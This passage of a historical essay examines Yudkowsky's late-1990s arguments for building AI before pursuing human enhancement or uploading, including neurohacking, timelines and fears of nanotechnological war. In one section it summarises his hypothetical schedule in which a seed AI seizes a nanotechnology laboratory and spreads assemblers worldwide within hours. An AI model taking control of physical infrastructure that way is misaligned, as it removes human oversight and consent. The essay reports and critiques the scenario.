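Evolution would therefore have found most of the very valuable improvements but missed many modest ones, though it would have missed fewer if several different mutations could produce the same modest improvement. Yudkowsky's law is about major enhancements, which evolution seems more likely to have found. But "major" refers to intelligence, while the calculation depends on descendants. A mutation that made someone much better at algebra might have added very little to the number of children they raised on the savannah.

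Bostrom and Sandberg cited two 2005 studies reporting that new variants of genes involved in brain development had arisen about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago and spread under strong selection. If so, the brain was still evolving and had not quite reached an optimum. But a gene can affect the brain's development without affecting intelligence, so these studies are weak evidence that simple ways to make people smarter remain.

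### A mind too messy to redesign

Algernon's Law concerns a single simple change. An enhanced person would probably need many changes, including some to the architecture of the mind, to surpass the human range by a wide margin. Yudkowsky had a separate argument against that.

Yudkowsky made this point on 28 July 1999 while arguing with den Otter, who wanted a group of people to upload themselves simultaneously and then improve themselves together. Yudkowsky replied that "human minds are too goddamn messy" and that nothing in their design prepared them for changes to their architecture. He thought an upload who tried to become superintelligent would be far more likely than an AI to go destructively insane. He said that even from a purely selfish point of view, he would rather trust an AI than himself.

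The case for machines needs this argument because an upload would share a machine's speed and ease of copying, and its owner could edit any neuron without surgery. Those advantages would not help if editing broke the brain's organisation. If Yudkowsky was right, it is better to start with a mind that programmers wrote than with one that began as a person.

His essay on Algernon's Law had already suggested how the damage might happen. Because the parts of a brain evolved together, each may work properly only with its usual signals and number of neurons. A part that gets more than its share may also drown out others that do similar work. An engineer who enlarges one part may have to adjust everything connected to it, and each change may require further adjustments.

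The two arguments are in tension. In the essay, Yudkowsky inferred hidden drawbacks partly because he thought the brain was too new to have many tightly interdependent parts. In 1999 he thought it too messy to redesign. An engineer has a better chance of safely changing parts that are loosely connected. If the parts depend closely on one another, evolution may have missed good designs because it could not change enough parts at once, so the absence of an improvement is weaker evidence that the improvement has a drawback. Both claims could still be true of different kinds of change, since a brain might tolerate small adjustments during growth but not the replacement of a major part in an adult. Yudkowsky didn't explain this in either place.

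He contrasted the brain with a "clean, elegant AI". Programmers usually divide a large program into modules and specify each one's inputs and outputs. If a new module meets the specification, the rest of the program should still work. This was a fair description of how people hoped to build a seed AI, but a system written by programmers can still be hard to change. EURISKO, for example, had failed in its attempts to rewrite its own control code.

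Trained neural networks fit Yudkowsky's picture even less. Many of their weights contribute to several abilities at once, so learning something new can damage what the network learned before, as SEAL's forgetting showed. A network is rather like the brain Yudkowsky described, in which one part gains at another's expense. Its great practical advantage over a biological brain, which an upload would share, is that engineers can save a copy before they change anything and go back to it if the change does harm.

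### Adding neurons

The strongest evidence against treating the brain as a dead end for enhancement is Yudkowsky's own claim that extra neurons improve a mental ability. In "Singularity Analysis", written a year and a half after his search-tree example, he said that human intelligence "can be very easily enhanced" this way, because the process that wires the growing brain could organise the extra neurons without any new design.

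This is consistent with the wording of Algernon's Law, since extra neurons need food and make the head larger. But those are the drawbacks a modern person can most easily tolerate, as Broderick, Finney and Yudkowsky all pointed out. Yudkowsky's list of ways round the law began with transplanting additional neural tissue. Because this exception is so large, the law is a poor reason to expect enhancement to fail.

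It does conflict with the search-tree example, in which twice as many neurons made one ability only slightly better. Yudkowsky's evidence for the more hopeful view was largely personal. He believed he was a natural example of the trade, unusually strong at analysing causes and designing software but weak at short-term planning. He acknowledged that most of the details were suspect, because he had put them into words only after he had the theory, and he had no brain scan to support it.

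Among people, brain size correlates only modestly with cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg reported a correlation of about 0.33, and the 2021 version gives about 0.4. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would go with a score about five or six points higher. Even if the larger brain causes the whole difference, that gain is far short of superintelligence, and nobody can safely extrapolate from it to a brain with twice as many neurons.

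Artificial networks offer a closer parallel to Yudkowsky's idea. Engineers have repeatedly made language models more capable by training larger ones, without working out in advance what each additional weight should do. Training fits all the parts to one another, much as he expected the growing brain to do with extra neurons. A messy system can therefore still benefit from being larger, provided that the new parts are there while it is learning. This requires another training run for a network, and starting before birth or in early childhood for a person.

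## The slow pace of neurosurgery and brain research

Yudkowsky wanted to operate on children because a growing brain is still dividing its neurons among different abilities. He called the project neurohacking. In a message of 7 August 1999, he explained that this mostly meant moving neurons from one ability to another, "robbing Peter to pay Paul", by constantly stimulating the favoured ability. Surgeons would do this with modified brain stimulators, originally developed for illnesses such as epilepsy. Neurohacking included drugs but not better habits of thought, which don't change the brain's hardware. In *Neurohacking*, however, Yudkowsky (2000) judged drugs too weak and too poorly localised to produce the kind of ability he had in mind.

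### Stimulating an emotion to strengthen an ability

The first difficulty was where to put the electrode, because Yudkowsky thought the abilities he most wanted to strengthen, such as analysing causes, had no clear location in the brain. Emotions seemed easier to reach, because many depend on compact structures deep in the brain. In his essay on Algernon's Law, Yudkowsky guessed that each emotion had evolved to activate particular abilities. Despair, for example, would prompt a search for the cause of repeated failures, and frustration would prompt an attempt to design a way round the obstacle. A stimulator at the site of one of these emotions would keep the matching ability in use, and he believed a young brain gives more neurons to the abilities it uses most and fewer to the others.

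The essay proposes that volunteers first think aloud while solving problems in a brain scanner, so that researchers could find a pattern of activity that appeared only when the volunteers used the target ability. The researchers would then look for an emotion that produced the same pattern, insert a test wire at its site, and see whether a mild current changed how the volunteer solved problems. Next they would implant stimulators in chimpanzees of several ages and leave them in place for a year. If the animals died, the researchers would need to learn why before anyone tried the procedure on humans. The last step would be to implant stimulators in children, or "wire up the kids". A team with a very large budget could skip most of these steps by stimulating every distinct emotion it could find and producing a dozen altered people for each.

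Most of this was guesswork. Yudkowsky cited a study in which people tried to solve anagrams that had no solution. Activity rose in two deep brain structures, the amygdala and the mammillary bodies, and fell in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. The study is evidence that futile effort affects these structures, but not that they switch on a reasoning ability, or that years of stimulation would give that ability more neurons. Yudkowsky also thought nobody could predict, without trying it, which abilities a subject would lose.

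### A sample of one

Yudkowsky's main evidence was his belief that he was a natural case, the result of some small accident in his brain that was probably present at birth. At eleven he scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the second-highest total among about 8,000 seventh-graders in a talent search. About a year later his mental energy collapsed and he stopped going to school. He argued that two such unusual things in one person probably had a single cause.

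The statistics don't support this very well, as he partly admitted. After writing the first version of the essay, he remembered that he had skipped a grade, so most of the other children were older than he was. He called the percentile on his report "totally worthless", but still put the odds of such ability at one in five million or less. Among six billion people, ordinary variation would produce about 1,200 at that level, so the score can't be used to tell an altered brain from that of an unusually clever child with a normal one.

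In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) offered himself for study as "the only known working sample". He would give his brain scans, his genes and permission to clone him to anyone planning a neurohacking project, even people whose ethics he strongly disagreed with, such as Saddam Hussein. Even if a scan had found an anomaly, it could not have shown that the anomaly caused his talents or that a surgeon could reproduce it in someone else. Nobody carried out the project on chimpanzees or children, so the method remains untested.

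### Waiting for a child to grow up

Even if the method worked, it would take a long time to produce anyone useful. On 4 August 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that a project aiming at real enhancement had to start with a child, "and ideally an infant". He would be surprised if the child could help with research before the age of 11 or so, and expected the most productive years to be 15 to 17. For an infant who had the operation in 2000, the dates are:

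2000 + 11 = 2011, for the first useful help

2000 + 15 = 2015 to 2000 + 17 = 2017, for the best work

He called this a ten-year lead time, which is about right for the first useful help but too short for the best work. The calculation also assumes that surgeons already knew what to do in 2000. The year of tests on chimpanzees would make every date a year later. Yudkowsky wanted a finished seed AI by 2010, but if surgeons learned only in 2011 that the first operations had disappointing results, a second group of infants would begin to help in 2022 and do their best work between 2026 and 2028.

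The surgeons might be able to judge an operation after only three years, since Yudkowsky said he had shown signs of his own condition by the age of three. They could also try many variations at once on different children. This would speed up the search for a method that worked, but the children wouldn't grow up any faster, and an infant from 2000 would still be 11 in 2011 however much money the project had.

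A programmer can rerun a program immediately. If each test takes a day, the programmer can complete about 4,000 of them in those eleven years, using the results of each in the next. On 7 August, however, Yudkowsky told another list member that he didn't expect people to run the last seed AIs over and over, because they would probably cost too much. Developers of large language models have a similar problem today. They can test ideas cheaply on small models, but training one of the largest takes a great deal of money and weeks or months, though that is still much less time than a child takes to grow up.

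The delay would also recur with every generation. In September 1998, Yudkowsky had described enhancement as a two-stage cycle in which smarter people improve the technology, which then produces smarter people. A seed AI would need only one stage, because it works on itself. If each new generation of people needs 15 years to reach its best work, three rounds of enhancement would take 45 years.

### Law and consent

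Yudkowsky thought neurohacking was probably the easiest way to reach the Singularity in strictly technical terms. The brain is resilient, the parts already exist, and he guessed a few million dollars would be enough for a team willing to "take casualties". But it was thoroughly illegal, and working in secret or in a poor country would add a lot to the cost.

Yudkowsky expected the public to be more hostile to altered people than to AI. On 3 August 1999, he argued that an altered human is easy to see and imagine, and therefore easy to hate. Nobody was going to let him experiment on 11-year-olds, and he doubted that he could work even with adults "except on some offshore hospital-boat". Programmers who feared a ban on AI could work anonymously and exchange encrypted messages, whereas surgeons need an operating theatre and a patient.

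He mostly discussed these rules as obstacles, but in his own essay he also told readers to obtain informed consent from the children themselves, not from their parents. This moral condition is stricter than the rules, because an infant can't give informed consent, and it excludes the subjects he considered ideal. Since 1983, US rules for federally funded research had generally allowed more than minor risks to a child only if the child stood to benefit directly. Those rules would make it very hard to justify brain surgery on a healthy infant for the sake of research the child might do fifteen years later.

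For these reasons Yudkowsky thought it would be more cost-effective to look for people whose brains were already unusual in the right way. The search would be legal, and some of these people would already be adults.

### Bradbury's prediction about adults

Robert Bradbury, a list member interested in the genetics of ageing, thought the law would give way. In *Neurohacking* (Bradbury 1999), he estimated that about half of intelligence was inherited and predicted that scientists would soon identify the genes responsible. Parents who expected to spend some $500,000 on raising a child would then want to select or engineer an intelligent one. Once that became normal, adults would demand to catch up. He conceded that Yudkowsky might never get to operate on children, but thought it more likely than not that Yudkowsky would have the chance to operate on adults by about 2010 to 2015.

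Yudkowsky replied the same day. "Too late," he wrote, though he would seize the chance if it came. He expected that an adult would need only a few months to adjust but would gain much less, because the neurons would already have specialized. Surgery might make adults more self-aware and better able to consciously control their abilities. He considered this a real step beyond the human, but thought such people would be more useful as trustworthy leaders than as designers of AI.

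He had rated surgery on adults more highly in his essay, revised only six months earlier. In it he supposed that the brain has separate machinery for explaining away its own mistakes, and that surgeons might be able to install a switch to turn it off. He thought this one change might add as much to intelligence as all his other techniques together. It would be reversible and fairly cheap, and it would work on adults, perhaps on thousands of scientists. If so, having to wait for children to grow up would hardly matter. But he believed in this machinery mainly because rationalising felt different to him from other kinds of thinking, and nobody knew where to put the switch.

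By the end of 2015 no surgeon was offering healthy adults an operation to make them smarter. The discovery that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects, also weakened Bradbury's genetic argument.

Genetic engineering would have been slow in any case. In September 1999, after news that researchers had bred mice that learned better than normal because of an altered gene, Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, pointed out that each round of improvement in humans would take two decades. Even if the technique were safe, legal and popular, he expected no measurable effect for 25 to 30 years. Leitl thought hand-coded AI would never matter, so he had no stake in Yudkowsky's plan.

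### What surgeons could do in the late 1990s

The epilepsy devices of the time were far from what Yudkowsky needed. Surgeons had tried brain electrodes against epilepsy since the 1970s, with disappointing results in controlled trials. In July 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a stimulator for epilepsy, but only in patients over 12. Its power unit sat in the chest and a wire ran to the vagus nerve in the neck, so no part of it touched the brain. In a trial of nearly 200 patients that Adrian Handforth and colleagues reported in the journal *Neurology* in 1998, strong stimulation reduced seizures by 28% on average, compared with 15% for the weak stimulation used as a control.

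Regulators approved a true brain stimulator that same summer, as a treatment for tremor. Surgeons pushed a thin lead with four metal contacts into the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each contact was about 1.5 millimetres long, so it affected many neurons at once. The treatment often worked very well, but its effect was much like that of destroying the same tissue, and doctors weren't sure why. The similarity raised doubts about neurohacking, which depended on stimulation making a region more active.

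Researchers had only begun to connect brains to computers. In 1998 the neurologist Philip Kennedy and the neurosurgeon Roy Bakay reported that a paralysed woman with an electrode in her cortex could switch its signal on and off at will. Another of their patients learned to move a cursor slowly across a screen.

The cochlear implant best supports Yudkowsky's belief in starting early. It turns sound into electrical pulses and feeds them to the nerve from the ear to the brain. By 2000 US regulators had approved it for deaf children as young as 12 months, and children who received one early generally learned to understand speech better than those who received one late. A young brain can evidently learn to use an electrode, and surgeons can legally implant one in an infant to treat a disability. But the implant gives a deaf child only part of an ability that most people already have.

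Bradbury hoped that adults could gain intelligence through faster links to outside computers, and thought existing implants had shown that this was feasible. Leitl replied that it would be like sticking a million wires into a floating balloon of jelly. He thought really useful implants would require nanotechnology to build, and perhaps drugs to make an adult brain as adaptable as a toddler's, and that by then engineers could use the same nanotechnology to make computers the size of buildings. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to produce weapons first, because weapons that work in the open air are much easier to make than machines that work safely inside a living body.

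A faster link would also have to carry information the brain could use. *Brain Implants & Technology Predictions* (Bradbury, 1999) contains Bradbury's correspondence with Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Dertouzos wrote that researchers could pass simple electronic signals to a brain but did not yet have a technical basis for passing human concepts. Bradbury expected finer maps of brain activity to solve this, though he wondered whether they would arrive before nanotechnology did. As of 2026, implants let some paralysed people control computers and turn attempted speech into text, but nobody has used one to raise a healthy person's intelligence above the human range.

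### Uploading without a superhuman helper

Yudkowsky thought den Otter's plan for a group upload would take even longer than surgery. In July 1999, he argued that nobody could faithfully transfer a mind to a computer without "a transhuman observer to help", and that anyone who tried before such an observer existed was a suicide volunteer. If he was right, uploading could not produce the first superhuman mind, because a faithful upload would already require one.

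Den Otter proposed to make uploading safe by testing it on animals of increasing complexity. If researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, he wrote, they could probably upload a human. He suggested that keen video-game players might volunteer for the first human tests, and that the risk would be small if the original brain stayed intact and the person could switch back to it. Yudkowsky had asked how an upload could safely become superintelligent. Den Otter answered that it would make copies of itself, run them very slowly, try different settings on them, and adopt the changes that worked.

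Animal tests would catch gross failures, such as an uploaded dog that no longer recognised its owner. But a dog can't report that its memories feel wrong, and it has no political convictions or mathematical skill to lose, so the first person to go through the procedure would still be taking a large risk. If the slow copies ran at a hundredth of normal speed, damage that normally takes a month to appear would take more than eight years to find. Yudkowsky also raised a moral objection, asking whether the copies would mind when den Otter killed them off.

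Yudkowsky's own claim was no better supported. He said he based it on looking at the technology and could be wrong, but he didn't identify any step that was beyond human researchers. The source for his forecast that uploading would be possible in 2040 counts against his claim. *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a Xerox report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, predicts that a complete analysis of the human brain's connections is "only a few decades away" thanks to ordinary improvements in microscopes, the cost of computing and programs that analyse images. Merkle's forecast concerned a map of the connections, though, which doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next or how those effects change as a person learns. A better microscope won't necessarily reveal which of these details a faithful copy must include.

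Yudkowsky took the 2040 date to refer to an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project that would upload a single person and destroy the brain in the process. Den Otter rejected destructive scanning because he thought it would kill him and create somebody else. He needed a non-destructive technology, which Yudkowsky expected about twenty years later.

Mapping has turned out to be slow. In 2024, 35 years after Merkle's report, researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to find and correct its mistakes, which is one of the main bottlenecks in mapping mammal brains.

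## Why some advocates of enhancement chose to build AI first

Yudkowsky didn't think the world had time to wait for uploading, even if it became possible in 2040. He expected somebody to develop nanotechnology within ten to fifteen years, and a war to follow that might kill everyone. So he looked for whichever technology could produce a superhuman mind before then.

On 1 August 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that if he did nothing, he expected nanotechnological war, then AI, then uploading. He was trying to speed up AI because it was "the first desirable item in the sequence". He said that if uploading had come before AI, he would have been a big fan of uploading and bothered with AI only as a toy.

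### The dates in the Plan

Five months later, on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky made *The Plan to Singularity* public. In an appendix, he gave each technology a "current rate, no Singularity" (CRNS) date, the year the technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other listed technologies came first. The date for uploading, for example, assumes that nobody has nanotechnology to help with it.

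| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | about 2010 | 0 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People enhanced as children begin to contribute | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | 50 |

Yudkowsky called these numbers his best guesses. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015. After adjusting for other experts' guesses and later developments, he estimated a 95% chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance by 2012. He moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of several breakthroughs and large new investments.

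These percentages show why he was in a hurry. If the remaining probability is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had only a 2.5% chance of arriving after 2020, when he expected AI. An AI finished in 2007 would have had a little over an 80% chance of arriving first. Moving the midpoint to 2010 lowered both chances. His target of 2010, or preferably 2005, meant bringing AI forward by ten to fifteen years.

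He thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in. Volunteers would write the basic architecture as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and companies would use early versions to find bugs and make programming cheaper. By his account, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that cut the cost of software could attract a whole industry. He hoped AI would then develop as fast as the Web had. He wanted about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so the project could last three years. Uploading had a thirty-year gap to close, and he thought its technologies were much harder to speed up.

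### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

Den Otter, who wanted people to become superhuman before anyone built a superhuman AI, doubted that the danger was so urgent. He pointed out that there had been no nuclear war in the more than fifty years since nuclear weapons were invented. He thought that even a full-scale nuclear war would leave most people alive, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody.

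Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would lack the features of nuclear weapons that had kept the peace. Only two countries had enough warheads to damage the planet. They had built them up gradually, so each could always retaliate, and any other country would need years to catch up and would probably be noticed. Nuclear weapons also don't copy themselves. With nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a complete arsenal within hours of developing the basic unit. There would be too many possible attackers for a balance of power, and nothing to discourage a first strike.

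This is a good reason not to rely on the nuclear precedent, provided nanotechnology works as Drexler described. But Yudkowsky admitted in the Plan that he couldn't find an explanation of what stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the necessary software would take. Those details would determine whether governments had hours or decades to prepare. He still thought most of the world's population would probably die, and he saw a significant chance that all life in the Solar System would.

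He also counted an ordinary nuclear war as a defeat, even if humanity survived it, because nanotechnology would then be more likely to arrive before AI. AI depended on a global computer network, which would be much harder to rebuild than the laboratory of Zyvex, a company trying to develop nanotechnology.

Den Otter preferred to prepare an escape. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He put nanotechnological war before 2015 and a seed AI, most realistically, in 2020. Den Otter concluded that they needed a vehicle to carry them into space. In July he argued that any nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy the world could also take people off it. He thought they could run or hide from tiny machines, but not from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had considered a similar plan, in which somebody would ideally design a complete lunar colony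 in advance, and Zyvex could use its first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, to go there and do the rest of its work in safety. But he thought engineers would need nanocomputers to produce such a design, so they couldn't do much before nanotechnology arrived.

A superhuman AI was supposed to end the danger by taking control of nanotechnology before anyone could use it as a weapon. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped this would happen. On 8 January 2008, a seed AI starts running on the world's spare computers. At 9 a.m. New York time, it gets past its last bottleneck and begins to redesign itself completely. By 10 a.m. it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Singularity Institute's basement and ordered an assembler. By 11 a.m. the assembler is quietly reproducing throughout the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs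 everywhere.

The five-hour schedule depends on the claims about speed and self-improvement that Hanson had questioned the year before. If an AI needed years to go from human to superhuman ability, programmers would have to finish the seed early enough for it to complete its self-improvement before the first assembler was built.

### How the Plan compares two futures

Yudkowsky called his method "navigation" and distinguished it from forecasting. A forecaster tries to predict what will happen, while a navigator estimates how much an action would change the probability of each possible future. For each action, the navigator multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total.

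Yudkowsky gave an example without working it out. One action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity. Another leads to a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of a Singularity. Let S be the value of a Singularity and W the harm done by the war, and count every other future as zero:

First action: 0.50 S − 0.30 W

Second action: 0.45 S − 0.20 W

The second action is better if 0.10 W is greater than 0.05 S, that is, if the war is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. In that case, a navigator should accept a slightly lower chance of a Singularity in exchange for the lower risk of war.

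Counting the other futures as zero is questionable, though, because Yudkowsky didn't think humanity could stay as it was. He believed that life as we know it would end either in destruction or in the invention of better minds. On that view, the futures with neither a war nor a Singularity are only undecided. They make up 20% of the first action's outcomes and 35% of the second's. If a fraction p of them eventually end in a Singularity and the rest in destruction, the total chances of a Singularity are:

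First action: 0.50 + 0.20 p

Second action: 0.45 + 0.35 p

The second action is now better if p is more than one third, however bad the war is. Delay is valuable if people are likely to use the extra time well. Den Otter thought they could use it to develop uploading, but Yudkowsky thought they were more likely to destroy themselves.

He said he had never done the arithmetic, because getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough. If small changes in the assumptions changed the advice, navigation was the wrong method for the decision. He took from the formula that an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities and how much better one future is than another.

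He applied this to people who would rather have a Singularity through uploading. Even if they were right that minds that began as humans would probably be nicer than minds that began as AIs, he argued, they shouldn't sabotage work on AI, because fighting among themselves would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely. This follows if the two Singularities are much closer in value to each other than either is to destruction. Den Otter rejected that premise because he expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone, which would make an AI Singularity something to prevent, like the war.

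### Twenty years or forty

Den Otter had been promoting his plan for a group upload since at least March 1999. The members would pool their money and brainpower and upload simultaneously so that none could gain power over the rest. Michael Lorrey, another list member, objected that somebody has to be first, and suggested screening the candidates with lie detectors and making them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that this would catch only the bad liars, and that even a real altruist might turn murderous after becoming superhuman.

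Yudkowsky called simultaneous uploading "a suggestion bordering on the absurd" on 23 July. He still expected nanotechnology in 2015 rather than 2010, and he assumed that the group would have to wait until the average person could upload, in 2060. By his count, den Otter would have to prevent three things:

2060 − 2015 = 45 years without nanotechnological war

2060 − 2020 = 40 years without AI

2060 − 2040 = 20 years in which nobody uploads early

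Den Otter recounted the next day. His group would upload as soon as anyone could, in 2040, and the Singularity would follow immediately:

2040 − 2015 = 25 years without nanotechnological war

2040 − 2020 = 20 years without AI

The recount is right for the plan he had in mind, but it limits the plan to people rich enough to be in the first wave. He advised anyone serious about survival to get rich. He also admitted that holding back AI for twenty years would be "very hard". More usefully, he pointed out that Yudkowsky himself expected nanotechnology five years before AI. If nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought, five years was long enough for it to wipe out civilisation.

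Yudkowsky also had a deadline to beat, and on 1 August he put his chance of success between 30 and 40 percent. But either AI or uploading would count as success, so he only had to bring one of them forward by a little over five years. He complained that den Otter wanted him to meet the same deadline with a technology twenty years further away, and to treat AI as a second deadline. He concluded that the gap was "too large".

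The two men also disagreed about whether the gap was fixed. Den Otter thought AI researchers were helping to create the odds they cited, and that a few of the best-known could make enhancement the most likely route by switching to it. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of AI researchers could do this for uploading, yet his own plan assumed that a determined group could bring AI forward by a decade or more. He argued that AI was different because software can attract volunteers and customers from the start, but he didn't estimate how much the same effort would speed up brain research.

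Den Otter and Yudkowsky also differed on tactics. Den Otter wanted to slow AI down, and remarked that stopping Yudkowsky wouldn't be all that hard. Yudkowsky replied that killing him would delay AI by only a few years, and that nobody can steer a car "by selectively shooting out the tires". He added that it would also kill one of the few people working on surgical enhancement. He said he did nothing to hold back nanotechnology, although he expected it to destroy the world, and only tried to get AI finished sooner.

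In early August den Otter noticed a more serious problem with the dates. *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes him comparing two of Yudkowsky's earlier statements, one that uploading would become possible in 2040 and another that nearly everything Drexler had written about would follow within a year of the first assembler. If an assembler appeared in 2015 and people survived, Drexler's machines might therefore make uploading possible around 2016 rather than 2040.

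Each CRNS date is defined on the assumption that none of the other technologies has arrived, which rules this out. The dates can therefore suggest which technology will come first, but they are a poor guide to what happens afterward. Yudkowsky could still answer that weapons would come before machines delicate enough to work on a brain, so few people would live to use those machines. His case against uploading then depends much more on how soon the war would start than on the year 2040.

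### A 1% chance against a 10% chance

On 25 July Yudkowsky tried to settle the argument with three probabilities, which Hughes quoted the next day. Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, since there were about six billion people, and gave 1% as an extremely optimistic estimate. His extremely pessimistic estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent was 10%. He concluded that concentrating on AI was ten times better.

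Hughes accepted both figures for uploading but asked what supported the 10%, and said he would stay unconvinced until he knew. He also wondered why Yudkowsky wanted open-source AI but not open-source nanotechnology, since openness would at least keep governments and companies from developing nanotechnology in secret. But Yudkowsky feared that too many people would have the technology, and openness might have made that problem worse.

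Yudkowsky said his actual estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent was 50%, because the evidence conflicted so much that one might as well flip a coin. A few days later he said it was 10% on some days and 70% on others. His reasons for expecting benevolence concerned how a superintelligence would choose its goals, but his argument was meant to work even if the chance was only 10%.

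Den Otter asked whether anyone would get into a machine that kills its occupant 90% of the time, and said the rational thing was to look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had offered him a 1% chance instead, and suspected that den Otter preferred the smaller chance because it seemed like one he could increase. Den Otter did think he could increase it. He saw no reason to limit the group to six members when it could have 600 or 6,000, and he believed very few people would want to join the first wave.

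The comparison has a bigger flaw. It treats being among the first uploads as the only way to benefit from uploading, but it lets everyone benefit from a kind AI. Suppose that a person has a 1% chance of being in the first group, and that the first group has a chance q of treating everyone else well. The person's total chance of a good outcome is then:

0.01 + 0.99 q

This equals 10% when q is about 9%. Yudkowsky's tenfold advantage therefore disappears if uploaded people are about as likely to be kind as his most pessimistic AI. Den Otter similarly argued that the altruists among the uploads would protect everyone else if the uploads kept their personalities, and that humanity would be no worse off than with an AI if they changed beyond recognition. He put the chance of survival above 10% for everyone, and at up to 50% for those taking part.

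Yudkowsky thought the uploads were much more likely to change beyond recognition, because human minds would not survive redesign intact. He also said an enhancement Singularity had so many preconditions that it would have to be far more desirable than an AI one to be worth pursuing. That is a better argument than the three probabilities, which leave out the chance that either technology will arrive before a war. If the war was only fifteen years away, a 10% chance with AI could easily be worth more than a 50% chance with uploading.

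Max More preferred enhancement without making a forecast. He wasn't sure how much anyone could influence the relative pace of the two kinds of research. He disagreed with den Otter that powerful minds would see each other as rivals, but he thought it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength. Unlike Moravec and perhaps Yudkowsky, he had no interest in being replaced by something better: "I want to *become* something better." Yudkowsky's dates were a reason to think this might come too late, but they had no bearing on whether More was right to want it.

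### Enhancement as a means to AI

When den Otter said that Yudkowsky considered enhancement a waste of time, Yudkowsky replied that he had never said so. He thought uploading was pretty much a waste of time, but wrote that "Neurohacking is a good thing." Den Otter hoped for a breakthrough in neurohacking within ten years, and Yudkowsky answered that this would only improve the odds for AI, because it would give him friends. He described his agenda as "using IA as a means to AI".

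Enhancement had a similar role in the Plan. If nanotechnology came first, researchers might attach tiny devices to individual neurons and try every way they could think of to increase a brain's raw power. Yudkowsky hoped this would produce someone who could quickly write a seed AI, or at least save humanity from the results of nanotechnology. He also proposed a method that people could try immediately, in which they would watch their own brain activity on a scanner and learn to recognise when they were rationalising. People trained this way, whom he called Zetetics, might be harder to corrupt, and a desperate government might even trust them with nanotechnology, though he considered this a remote possibility.

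His table dates a later kind of Zetetic, adults with re-engineered brains, to 2015, five years before AI. The headbands have the same date as AI. The dates therefore explain why he chose AI over uploading, but not over these other forms of enhancement. He expected the re-engineered adults to be more rational but not superhuman, so their early date may not matter much. The headbands are harder to dismiss, because Vinge had thought that a close enough link between a person and a computer could produce a superhuman mind.

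This weakens Yudkowsky's reply to den Otter. On 22 July Billy Brown, the list member who had expected engineers to add a sense for code bit by bit, advised den Otter to forget about uploading for now and concentrate on neural interfaces, which would raise intelligence much sooner. Brown expected much of the population to be running mostly in software already by the time anyone could upload a whole person. Den Otter fully agreed. He explained that by "uploading technology" he had meant the entire range of neural interfaces and enhancements, and that it deserved extra effort because it was harder than AI. A gradual route like Brown's might have begun to produce results around 2020, but Yudkowsky kept comparing AI with uploading in 2040.

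He needed other arguments for preferring AI to the headbands. One was that people could speed AI up more easily, and another was that a brain is too messy to improve very far, even with a computer attached. He said little about the choice in the Plan itself. According to the contents list, the section "IA and AI" takes up four of the 403 kilobytes, compared with 28 for what to do if nanotechnology came first.

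### What became of the deadline

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described, let alone a self-replicating weapon. Yudkowsky had put the chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020 at roughly 2.5%, so his forecast was badly wrong even with its wide range. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists it among several predictions that proved wrong or overconfident. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the justification for founding the Singularity Institute, because its founders thought only an aligned superintelligence, built quickly, could manage the danger.

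Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel later had second thoughts about parts of the post. He said he would either drop its overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly, but this doesn't make the forecast about nanotechnology any more accurate.

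The dates had never had much support. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the Plan that he wasn't explaining where he got them, and said he might do so on a separate page someday. Between July 1999 and the Plan, he moved the date for nanotechnology from 2015 to 2010 but left AI at 2020, which doubled the gap he had to close from five years to ten.

Part of the ordering has held up better than the dates. AI came much closer to human ability in the 2020s than uploading did, and no enhanced children are helping with research. Someone betting in 1999 on which route would get further in 25 years would have done well to follow Yudkowsky. But he used the order to decide what to hurry, and he saw a need to hurry because of the war. Without the war, the main drawback of waiting for a safer method would have been the delay.

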